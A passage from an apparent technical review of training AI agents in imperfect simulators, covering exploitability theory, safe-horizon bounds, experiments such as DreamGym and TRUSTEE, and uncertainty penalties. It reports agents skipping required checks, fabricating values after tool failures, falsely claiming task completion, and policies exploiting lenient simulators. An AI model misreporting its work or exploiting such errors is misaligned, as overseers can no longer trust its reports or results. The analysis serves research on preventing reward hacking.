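(The original uses the infimum and supremum, which equal the minimum and maximum when there are finitely many policies.) The last term is the largest overestimate of any policy, so one badly overrated policy can make it large. The term before it stays small as long as there is at least one good policy that the simulator does not underrate by much.

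In the refund example with q = 0.7, the largest overestimate is 0.35, for policy B. The minimum, 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, is also at policy B. The bound is therefore 0.30, which equals the real loss from choosing B over A.

Now suppose the simulator accepts no ineligible refunds but rejects a fraction r of the valid ones. Policy A scores 0.8 − 0.3r and policy B scores 0.5 − 0.5r, so A scores higher for every value of r. But when r is 1, A does no better than an agent that escalates every request, so training does not favor learning to issue refunds.

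A strict error can also reverse the ranking if it affects only the better policy. Suppose the order lookup wrongly fails in half of all tasks, so policy A fails those tasks. A then scores 40% in simulation and B scores 50%. Training would choose B and lose the same 30 points. An agent that could retry the lookup or confirm eligibility in another way might avoid this.

Buckman and colleagues expect overestimates to be the more common problem because most tasks have many bad policies, few good ones and too little data to rate them all. They propose assuming the worst where data is scarce. The methods MOPO and MOReL use a similar idea and discourage the agent from relying on uncertain predictions.

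### Habits that training would reward

A lenient simulator can favor policies that skip checks, such as policy B. Some agents already skip them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. If a grader accepts such reports, reading every file adds steps without increasing the reward.

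Training may also reward an agent for ignoring errors. Suppose an order lookup times out, but the agent issues the refund anyway and the simulator confirms it. The agent gets the same reward in fewer steps than if it had retried the lookup.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents responded to 10% to 25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt, by stating a value they did not have or inventing a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply signalled the failure. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. A simulator that replaces error messages with plausible results removes this signal.

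Training can also reward a third habit, reporting completion without verification. When a simulator falsely confirms a payment, an agent that looks it up may find that it doesn't exist and lose a reward it would otherwise have received. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims of success with the actual database state in AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures. Language models judging the rollouts tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion, so a grader of this kind could reward the habit.

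These studies show that agents sometimes behave this way already, and training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs in some rollouts. None of the studies traces the behaviour to training in a simulator.

### When a simulator is exploitable

*RENEW* describes model exploitation as something a policy does: it discovers steps that the simulator gets wrong and uses them to earn returns that do not carry over to reality. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, instead define it as a property of the simulator. Let J(π) be the real value of policy π, meaning its expected total reward, and Ĵ(π) its value in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

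J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, the policy that does better in the simulator does worse in reality. The refund simulator meets this definition at q = 0.7, with A as π and B as π′.

Their main theorem concerns rich sets of policies, in which a developer can adjust the probability of every action by small amounts in any direction. It assumes that some policies do better than others, both in reality and in the simulator. If the simulator then orders the policies differently from reality in any way, it is exploitable. This holds even when the difference is a tie, with the simulator rating two policies as equal when one is really better. On a rich set, there must then also be two policies that the simulator ranks in the opposite order from reality.

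The proof uses small changes to a policy. A policy's value is a smooth function of its action probabilities, so at each point the real and simulated values each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises the simulated value and lowers the real one, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two orderings are identical. The result still holds when the set contains only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies.

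A simulator can rank two policies in the wrong order without affecting training. In the refund example, suppose q is only 0.1, so policy B scores 55% in simulation. A very cautious policy that checks every order, refunds one in 25 eligible requests and escalates everything else scores 52% in both simulation and reality. It is better than B in reality but worse in simulation, so the simulator is exploitable. But policy A scores 80%, so training would still favor it over both.

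When the list of policies is finite, a simulator is not always exploitable. For example, if A and B are the only options, the refund simulator is exploitable only when q exceeds 0.6.

### The safe horizon

Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance, ε, to exclude trivial reversals. A simulator is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher in reality by more than ε and the other scores higher in the simulator by more than ε. They then calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal becomes possible.

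The calculation multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, so later rewards count for less. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ = 0.9. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

The simulator's error, δ, is its worst error on any single step:

δ = max over s, a of ½ Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|

Here P and P̂ are the real and simulated probabilities of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The error is 0 if the probabilities always agree and 1 if, for some action, the simulator and reality never lead to the same state.

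An earlier result limits the difference between any policy's real and simulated value to

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If two policies swap places by more than ε on both sides, their two errors must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible when B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For a transition error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1, this is ½ [1.1 + √(0.81 + 40)], or about 3.7 steps. The next table keeps the tolerance at 0.1 and varies the error.

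| Worst error on a single step (δ) | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.56 |
| 0.01 | 3.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.10 |

The last row applies to any simulator that always accepts one particular invalid action. If the real shop always refuses a certain refund and the simulator always pays it, the two never reach the same next state, so δ = 1. The square root then simplifies to 1 + ε, and the safe horizon is also 1 + ε, or 1.1 steps. Because δ is a maximum, it stays at 1 even if the simulator is perfect on every other action.

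The formula is stricter than necessary for agents that receive one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of a task. With δ = 0.01, a simulated rollout can match the real one for ten steps with a probability of at least 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The expected rewards then differ by less than 0.1, so the same tolerance allows ten steps instead of 3.7. With δ = 1, this calculation gives no guarantee even for one step.

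A pair of policies may not count as a reversal even when the simulator favours the much worse one. At q = 0.7, for example, policy A is better by 0.30 in reality, but the simulator favours policy B by 0.05, which is below a tolerance of 0.1. The safe horizon gives a stronger guarantee than the definition. Within it, no policy's simulated value is wrong by more than ε, so the policy with the highest simulated value is at most 2ε worse in reality than the best policy.

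### Whether training finds the errors

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but the difference may be small, and a given training run may not find it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate the first point with invented environments with three states and a horizon of 10. One simulator had a worst-case error of 0.81, and its largest reversal was 0.66, far below the theoretical limit of 8.79. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35. A third mixed the real probabilities with random noise and was wrong on every action, yet kept the policies in the right order.

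The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that sees the complete state. Agents that use websites or order systems usually see only part of it. An agent's beliefs about the hidden facts can be treated as the state, but these beliefs vary continuously, so the number of states is no longer finite.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) provides evidence that training does find such errors. Singh trained walking policies inside learned simulators of a four-legged robot, then tested them in a separate physics program. Three of the simulators had been trained on a short recording in which the robot never fell. The policies trained in them had simulated returns of 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the original developers' released simulator. In the physics program, those three policies fell in every episode, while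 the policy from the released simulator fell in 10%.

The three simulators had predicted falls in at most 0.2% of episodes. Their policies had also moved into situations far from the recorded data, where the simulators had little basis for predictions. Singh calls this model exploitation. Missing falls may not be the whole cause. A simulator trained on 6 million more varied steps also failed to produce a walking policy, though partly because of mistakes in how Singh trained it.

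Other results suggest that exploitation can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses a learned model to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first action, then replans. When the task was to swing up a jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed little. Its developers attribute this to the short planning horizon and constant replanning, which correct errors before they build up. An agent trained through whole tasks in a simulator lacks both of these safeguards.

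*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested whether a trained agent could predict the judgments of its language-model simulator. The researchers took 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, with one plan that had scored well and one that had not. When they asked the agent's model which plan the simulator would prefer, the model could not reliably tell. They take this as evidence that the agent had not simply learned to exploit the simulator's preferences.

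An agent can benefit from an error without being able to predict it, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The Doom agent, a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers, learned to make fireballs vanish even though it could not explain why that worked.

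## What happens when agents trained in simulators meet the real environment

Training in a lenient simulator can favour a worse policy, such as refunding every customer without a check. However, agents trained with four language-model simulators mostly improved on tests outside the simulator. Most of these tests ran on benchmark software instead of live services, but the software applies fixed rules to each action and does not repeat the simulator's false confirmations.

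A higher score in the real environment shows only that the benefits of simulated practice outweighed the harm. In the same training run, an agent can learn to write correct tool calls and to skip a check. To tell whether leniency did any harm, researchers would also need to know how often the simulator accepted invalid actions.

### Tool use with and without injected errors

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent on tool-use tasks in which their largest simulator generated the tools' replies. They then tested the agent on two benchmarks that use real software. Tool Decathlon has multi-step tasks across 32 applications, and MCPMark has 127 tasks involving services such as GitHub and Notion. Both use programs to check the results. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

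| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated training | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain simulation | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The control instructions use error injection, which makes simulated calls fail on purpose, to give the agent practice with problems that real systems rarely produce. They can specify occasional server errors, batch operations that partly fail, or results that arrive incomplete or spread over several pages.

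The Qwen Team attributes the poor result of plain simulation to a lack of grounding. In its account, the simulator had too little information to reply faithfully, so the training signal was too noisy to teach the agent much. The agent lost less than one point on Tool Decathlon and gained the equivalent of about four tasks on MCPMark. These changes are small enough that the training may have had no effect, so the scores do not show that plain simulation made the agent worse.

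The comparison does not isolate the effect of leniency, because the instructions changed several things at once. Besides the errors, they specified the reply format and the final state that counts as success. The full prompt also summarised the hidden state, such as database contents and permissions, from runs that strong agents had completed with real tools. Knowing the state reduces both lenient and strict errors, and a clear success criterion reduces the grader's errors. Any of these changes could explain the roughly 12 extra MCPMark tasks the agent completed. The team do not report how often either version of the simulator accepted an invalid call.

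They argue that testing with real software eliminates the concern that the agent merely exploited the simulator's quirks or answers leaked through the instructions. The tests show that the overall gain carries over to real tools, but they can't rule out that the agent also picked up some bad habits that hurt its performance less than the rest of the training helped.

Error injection mainly makes up for errors that the simulator skips. A simulated timeout can teach the agent to retry a valid call, but it does not make the simulator refuse an invalid one. Random errors can favour shortcuts if the agent has no chance to retry. If 5% of calls fail, a plan with one call fails 5% of the time, while a plan that adds a second call to check first fails almost 10% of the time. To correct leniency, the developer has to specify which invalid actions the simulator must refuse.

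### Two simulators for the same agent

The Qwen Team also compared two simulators on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle everyday digital work such as email, scheduling and file management. They used a small set of real rollouts to create about 4,000 simulated environments, each with a written starting state. They trained the same agent with each simulator and tested it on two OpenClaw benchmarks, averaging three runs.

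| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Qwen-AgentWorld also scores higher on AgentWorldBench (58.71 against 50.81), so more faithful replies coincided with a better agent. That score does not separate lenient from strict errors, so it is unclear which kind did more harm.

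The OpenClaw experiment also bears on the tool-use result. The team describe giving these environments detailed starting states but mention no injected errors, and the agent still improved by 4.3 and 7.1 points. This suggests that information about the state matters more than injected errors, and the team call state the bottleneck. However, the two experiments used different tasks and different versions of the agent.

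### A search engine that withholds answers

For web search, the team made the simulator harsher than the real system. They built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphone models that do not exist. The agent cannot answer from memory, so it has to search. The simulator's instructions require result snippets to "tease information without fully answering", so the agent has to open the pages.

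The team then tested the agent on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require filling in tables with information from the real web. Its score for individual table cells, which combines accuracy and completeness, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. Training the same agent with a live search engine instead raised the score to 45.6 over the same 60 steps.

The agent trained in simulation learned to open more pages, about 4.0 per task, up from 2.5. The agent trained with the live engine opened 1.5, because real snippets often contain enough information. Reading more pages may have helped on WideSearch, much as practice in a slightly harder game helped the Doom agent.

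The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, and the two runs differed in more than their snippets, since one used invented facts and the other used the live web. It also provides little evidence about simulators that accept invalid actions, because a search engine rarely refuses a query. Simulated training added 3.9 points to the score of a much larger agent, which started at 70.1.

### Training the agent to predict replies

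The Qwen Team also tried a method that avoids simulated practice. They trained the agent itself to predict what real environments return, one step at a time. It then scored higher on all seven agent benchmarks they used. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

The team attribute this to the agent making better predictions before it acts. When the agent's reasoning included a prediction of the environment's next response, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a mail server. Before the training, it wrongly expected that changing the delivery route would be enough. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the recipient before checking the route, so it fixed the list of recipients instead.

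This training never rewards the agent for completing a simulated task, so the agent cannot earn reward by taking a shortcut that the simulator falsely confirms as a success. The reward still depends partly on a judging model, and the simulator had learned to get higher scores from that model by praising itself.

### Simia: error messages that explain too much

In Simia, o4-mini also grades the agent, so one false confirmation can earn the reward. Even so, training in the simulator worked slightly better than training in the real environment on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. Li, Inan and colleagues first trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate simulated rollouts. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that need one application and tested the agent on tasks that need two or three. The table gives its success rates in the benchmark's own software.

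| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then practice in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The lead over training in the real environment is small. Nearly all the OfficeBench percentages in the paper are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so the lead is probably about two tasks in the first column and three in the second.

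Li, Inan and colleagues explain the lead with an example. When the agent makes a mistake, the real environment returns a short, fixed failure message. The simulator instead explains the problem, for instance that a meeting overlaps with a lunch break. The agent then corrects its plan and earns the reward. The explanation makes the simulated task easier than the real one, although the faulty action still fails and earns no reward.

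The paper does not report how often the office simulator follows its instruction to reject invalid actions. The instructions for customer-service tasks let the simulator invent more. If the reference conversation does not contain the result of a tool call, o4-mini must "generate reasonable results". In one example, the agent looks up a customer whose profile is missing from the reference conversation, and the simulator makes up an address, a date of birth and a credit card.

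Training in the simulator raised the average success rate on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks from 40.1% to 42.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.3% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B. The benchmark's tools are real programs, but GPT-4.1 plays the customer. The researchers did not train an agent in the benchmark's own environment for comparison, so it is unclear whether the invented records limited the gains.

### DreamGym: simulated practice followed by real practice

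*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DreamGym, which also uses one model to write both the next observation and the reward. The simulator is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers trained on recorded rollouts. They tested agents trained with this simulator in the original environments: WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on working copies of websites.

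Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of reinforcement learning, each with three agents and two training algorithms. The table shows the average of the six success rates for each kind.

| Training | Real steps during agent training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
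| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Agents trained only in DreamGym nearly matched agents trained in the real environment on WebShop and did somewhat worse than them on ALFWorld. They still depended on real data, because the simulator was trained on 3,600 to 5,200 recorded rollouts per environment, or 36,000 to 52,000 real steps at about ten steps per rollout. However, a simulator trained on only 10,000 steps could also produce a competitive WebShop agent.

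The WebArena-Lite result needs more caution. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% for agents trained only in DreamGym, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5%. The researchers could also run only four sessions at once when training in the real environment, some rollouts failed to execute properly, and the benchmark's evaluator misjudged some tasks. DreamGym's advantage may therefore come partly from problems with the real training.

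Adding 5,000 real steps after simulated practice improved all 12 combinations of agent and algorithm on WebShop and ALFWorld. On WebArena-Lite, it improved three combinations, worsened two and left one unchanged. The real steps may have corrected habits that the agents learned from the simulator's errors, but any extra training might have helped. Giving other agents 5,000 more simulated steps instead would have distinguished between these explanations.

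DreamGym is meant to respond to an invalid action by moving to a failure state and giving no reward. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 simulated rollouts on consistency, diversity, informativeness and hallucination, but these ratings do not measure how often the simulator accepts invalid actions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the simulator hallucinated more, and the agent's WebShop success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8%. The simulated observations also became less informative, so hallucination may not fully explain the drop.

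Two parts of DreamGym could make leniency worse, although the researchers do not test for this. The simulator consults similar past rollouts, including ones it generated itself, so a false confirmation could become an example for later replies. The system also creates new tasks from those on which the agent's results vary most. For n attempts with rewards rᵢ and an average reward of r̄, it calculates:

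V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

With rewards of 0 or 1, V is highest, at 0.25, when half the attempts succeed. Chen and colleagues take mixed results as a sign that a task is possible but challenging. In a lenient simulator, mixed results can also occur when the task is impossible but the simulator sometimes accepts a failed attempt. If it wrongly accepts four of eight attempts, the task gets the highest possible V, and the system creates more tasks like it.

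Chen and colleagues also derive a condition under which improvement in the simulator guarantees improvement in reality. With rewards between 0 and 1, the main step of the proof is:

real gain ≥ simulated gain − 2 [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γε_P / (1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the simulator's largest error in any reward, ε_P is the worst single-step error (δ in the safe-horizon formula), and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the simulated gain is at most 10. Even if every reward is correct, the amount subtracted is 360ε_P, so the formula can guarantee improvement only if ε_P is below about 0.028. The researchers expect both errors to be very small in practice, but the experiments above measure neither. As with the safe horizon, one invalid action that the simulator always accepts voids the guarantee, although the agent can still improve in the real environment.

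### One free model in every role

In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further and simulate the whole environment with Qwen3-8B, a free 8-billion-parameter model. In their system, TRUSTEE, this model generates the tasks, simulates the user and the tools' replies, and grades the agent. In one experiment, the agent also started as a copy of Qwen3-8B.

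For each call, the simulator has to check that the tool exists and that the arguments are complete, of the right type and plausible. It then writes either a result or an error message, and rates the call −1, 0 or 1. In the main experiments, the reward comes from Qwen3-8B, which grades the finished rollout separately, rather than from these ratings. When the researchers used the ratings of individual turns as the reward, a smaller agent's score on multi-turn tasks fell from 35.6% to 33.0%.

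The agents were tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which uses a program to check tool calls, and on τ²-bench. The table shows some of the success rates before and after training.

| Agent | BFCL, single-turn "Live" tasks | BFCL, multi-turn tasks | τ²-bench, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.7% → 72.5% | 0.0% → 7.9% | 4.4% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.2% → 81.4% | 32.1% → 35.6% | 27.2% → 28.1% |
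| Qwen3-8B | 80.3% → 82.2% | 39.9% → 46.4% | 43.0% → 45.6% |

The large gain for Qwen3-8B-Base probably came from learning the correct format for tool calls, since this model had not been trained as an assistant. An agent can learn this format from a simulator even if many of the simulator's replies are wrong. The other two agents could already use tools, and their 95% confidence intervals before and after training overlap in every test.

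Tang and colleagues tested the grader on 410 rollouts, most with a known correct verdict. It passed 93% of the correct rollouts, and 72% of the rollouts it passed were correct. Together with its overall accuracy of 87%, these figures imply that it passed about 45 of 287 incorrect rollouts, a false acceptance rate of about 16%. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because when the researchers inspected 20 rollouts that the reference program had marked as incorrect, half were correct.

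This test measures only the grader. To evaluate the simulated tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 100 rollouts, giving them an average of 3.77 out of 5, but this score does not distinguish lenient errors from strict ones. Qwen3-8B's improvement therefore shows that training can work despite a fairly lenient grader, at least when the agent is tested on short tasks with well-defined calls.

The grader's standards also become stricter during training. At first, the agent only has to meet the user's request, so the grader may accept a clumsy solution, which is less harmful than accepting a false one. Later, the agent must also use the expected tools correctly, invent nothing, avoid unnecessary calls and work efficiently. Qwen3-8B scored 46.4% on multi-turn tasks with this schedule and 43.1% when all five criteria applied from the start. A lenient start may therefore help an agent learn, although the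 difference is small enough to be due to chance.

A larger simulator did not reliably produce a better agent. When a compressed version of Qwen3.5-397B replaced Qwen3-8B as the simulator, the 8B agent's multi-turn score was only 41.3%, while the 4B agent's was 37.9%, about two points higher than before. The simulator made a clear difference in the OpenClaw experiment, but Qwen-AgentWorld, the simulator used there, had been specially trained for that role, and the larger model here had not.

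Tang and colleagues also tested the released Simia agent based on Qwen3-8B. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, it scored 2.0%, against 39.9% for the original Qwen3-8B. On τ²-bench, it beat the original model on airline tasks (38.0% against 24.0%) but did worse on retail tasks (35.1% against 43.0%), although its developers had reported a large improvement on both. The drop on BFCL could come from narrow training on customer service or a different tool-call format, so it is not evidence that Simia was too lenient.

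### Websites with impossible tasks

Simulated environments can also contain tasks that no agent could complete. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 500 websites that a language model had generated, including shops, banks and government services. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, contradictory prices and missing buttons. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed.

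A program checks whether each task can be completed by searching for a sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, that leads to the required final state. Other checks look for broken links, invalid data and contradictions between pages. The system repairs the defects in order of importance, then checks the affected pages again. After three rounds, 90.7% of the tasks could be completed, and the final version reached 94.8%. People attempting the tasks succeeded 91.4% of the time on the repaired sites, compared with 36.9% on the original ones.

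The researchers then trained a small agent on 350 of the sites and tested it on 75 others. It completed 58.7% of the tasks after training with the full system. Without the check for impossible tasks, only 75.6% of the tasks could be completed and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%.

An impossible task acts like a strict error, not a lenient one, because it withholds the reward even when the agent does everything right.

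Impossible tasks also make leniency more harmful, because any success on such a task is false. Suppose an agent completes 20% of the possible tasks and the grader passes 5% of failed attempts. If every task is possible, 1,000 attempts produce 200 real successes and 40 false ones, so 17% of the rewards are false. If only 48.6% of the tasks are possible, 1,000 attempts produce about 97 real successes and 45 false ones, so 32% of the rewards are false. Removing the impossible tasks would nearly halve that share without changing the grader.

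One experiment by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues comes closer to testing leniency. In their system, ordinary code handles most actions, such as following a link. When an action changes stored data, such as placing an order, a model proposes the change and a program checks it against the site's rules. If the change breaks a rule, the system rejects it and reduces the agent's reward.

When the researchers removed this check, the share of data changes that broke a rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the agent's success rate fell from 58.7% to 48.1%. The share of tasks that could be completed hardly changed, so impossible tasks do not explain the drop. Accepting invalid changes may well have harmed the agent, but some of these changes could have made tasks harder instead of easier. Removing the check presumably also removed the penalty for rejected changes, and that penalty may have taught the agent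 to avoid such changes.

The agent's success rates in this experiment were also measured on other generated websites, not real ones. The researchers report that their full system improves results on WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the check on data changes.

None of these experiments varies only the false acceptance rate and then measures the trained agent's performance in the real environment. They show that agents can improve by practicing in imperfect simulators, but not how much leniency reduces that improvement, or at what false acceptance rate the training would start to do more harm than good.

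## Whether uncertainty penalties catch false success

Some researchers try to prevent model exploitation by lowering the agent's reward wherever the simulator is likely to be wrong. This approach, called pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data without acting in the real environment. In that setting, the simulator is usually a small neural network that predicts how a robot will move.

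Pessimism requires an estimate of where the simulator is wrong, and most methods base that estimate on how much its predictions vary. The predictions vary if the simulator confirms an ineligible refund on some attempts and rejects it on others, but not if it confirms the refund every time.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with a penalised reward:

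r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the simulator's error when the agent takes action a in state s, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The agent then trains on r̃ with an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

The method has a guarantee, but only if u is never smaller than the true error:

D(P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a)) ≤ u(s, a) for every s and a

D is a distance between the simulated and real probabilities of the next state. For rewards between 0 and 1, it can be the error measure from the safe-horizon formula. In the theory, λ is then γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The weight is this large because one wrong step can affect every later reward.

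If the condition holds, no policy's penalised score in the simulator exceeds its real score, so a hallucinated success cannot make a policy look better than it is. Provided that training finds the policy with the best penalised score, π̂, its real value also satisfies:

J(π̂) ≥ maxπ [J(π) − 2λ · ε(π)]

Here ε(π) is the expected discounted total of u over a simulated rollout of π. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that keeps to actions with small error estimates, such as the policy that produced the recorded data.

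The true error is unknown without the real environment, so Yu and colleagues estimate it. They train several networks that each predict an average outcome and a standard deviation, and set u to the largest standard deviation. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and leave the choice of λ to the developer.

MOPO still worked well on simulated robots. In 11 of 12 tests, it scored higher than MBPO, the method it extends, which has no penalty. MOPO's average score was 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

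### Stopping the rollout where models disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all pairs of state and action into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the developer can guarantee that the simulator's error there is at most α. When the agent reaches an unknown pair, the simulator moves it to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards in HALT add up to −10.

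In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and measure their largest disagreement:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

Here fᵢ(s, a) is the next state network i predicts. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the action counts as unknown. Agreement does not prove that the networks are right, so this test does not provide the guarantee the theory requires either.

On four simulated robots, training without this safeguard often began well, but on three of them the real score could drop quickly after a few hundred updates. With the safeguard, learning was stable, and the simulated score never rose far above the real one. This is good evidence that pessimism can prevent exploitation when disagreement predicts error fairly well.

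The main practical difference from MOPO is that HALT ends all useful progress. Yu and colleagues note that a penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

### When leniency varies from sample to sample

We can test the condition on the refund example. A language-model simulator does not output a standard deviation for a refund, so a developer can draw several replies to the same call, label each one as an acceptance (1) or a refusal (0), and use the standard deviation of the labels as u.

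Suppose the simulator accepts each ineligible refund with a probability of q = 0.7, independently each time. The standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. It is zero for eligible refunds, which the simulator always accepts. Policy B issues an ineligible refund in half of its tasks, so its penalised score is:

0.85 − 0.5 × 0.46λ ≈ 0.85 − 0.23λ

Policy A issues no ineligible refunds and keeps its score of 0.80. It overtakes policy B when λ is above about 0.22.

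This ranks the two policies correctly again, which is the kind of safety that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls for. MOPO's guarantee is stricter. The simulator overestimates the reward of an ineligible refund by 0.7, so λ must be at least 0.7/0.46, or about 1.53, to bring policy B's penalised score down to its real score of 50%.

The next table shows the weight that the ranking requires at higher acceptance rates.

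| False acceptance rate q | Standard deviation | Policy B, simulated | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 99.5% | 3.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | no weight is enough |

The standard deviation is largest at q = 0.5 and falls on either side, so above 0.5 the penalty gets weaker as the simulator gets more lenient.

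The developer also has to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of replies. With five replies per call and q = 0.7, the simulator accepts 17% of ineligible orders in all five replies (0.7⁵), so the penalty for those orders is zero. The estimate averages about 0.37 instead of 0.46, which raises the required weight only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.27, but the method now needs five simulator calls for every action.

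MOReL's rule would work here too. If four simulators each accept an ineligible refund with an independent probability of 0.7, all four accept it in 24% of cases. In nearly all the other cases they disagree and the rollout stops. Even if stopping carries no penalty beyond the lost reward, policy B scores only 62%.

### When the simulator always accepts the same orders

Now suppose 70% of ineligible orders are past the return period and the other 30% have already been refunded. The simulator never checks the date, but it always refuses a second refund. Its false acceptance rate is still 0.7, and policy B still scores 85%.

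This time, every sample gives the same answer, so the standard deviation for each order is zero. The penalty is therefore zero, and policy B stays ahead of policy A whatever the penalty's weight. The true error for a late refund is 1, the highest possible value, but the estimate is 0, so MOPO's condition fails. The outputs of MOReL's four simulators would also match, so the rollout would continue.

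Training could also find a policy that looks better than B. An agent that checks only for an earlier refund, and otherwise pays, would succeed in 100% of simulated tasks but 65% of real ones, because it has learned exactly the rules that the simulator enforces. A penalty based on variation would make this kind of policy more attractive, because it discourages reliance on unstable errors but not on stable ones.

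Some developers remove variation on purpose. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) trains agents with tools that a language model simulates. The same action can lead to different results in different rollouts, which makes it harder to judge whether the action was good. The paper therefore gives the simulator a memory of earlier calls and replies so that it can answer equivalent calls consistently. If the first reply was a false confirmation, the memory could turn a random error into a systematic one. To use an uncertainty penalty, a developer would have to measure the variation with the memory switched off.

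### Why several language models may share an error

Repeated samples from one language model show how random its output is, not whether it has learned the shop's rules. If training has biased it strongly toward successful refunds, nearly every sample will contain a confirmation.

MOPO and MOReL reduce this problem by training several networks from different random starting points. These networks often make different predictions where the recorded data gives little guidance. Copies of a language model fine-tuned on the same rollouts are less independent. They start with the same pretrained weights, so they begin with the same general predictions about shops. Any gaps in the rollouts, such as refusals that a filter removed, also affect every copy. Models from different companies have separate weights, but they are trained on largely similar text.

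This is an inference from how developers build these models, not a measurement of shared leniency. EnvSimBench offers some support, but only for strict errors. Models from different companies rejected the same valid wildlife observations. Not all models did, so an ensemble of different models would have shown some disagreement. Mixing models from several companies should therefore catch more errors than sampling one model repeatedly.

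### Confident predictions about unfamiliar situations

Agreement can be misleading even when the simulator has no relevant experience. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that a state and an action may each be familiar while the combination is new. In the refund example, the records may contain many late orders, which staff declined, and many refunds for eligible orders, but no refund for a late order. The simulator can still predict a clear success for that combination.

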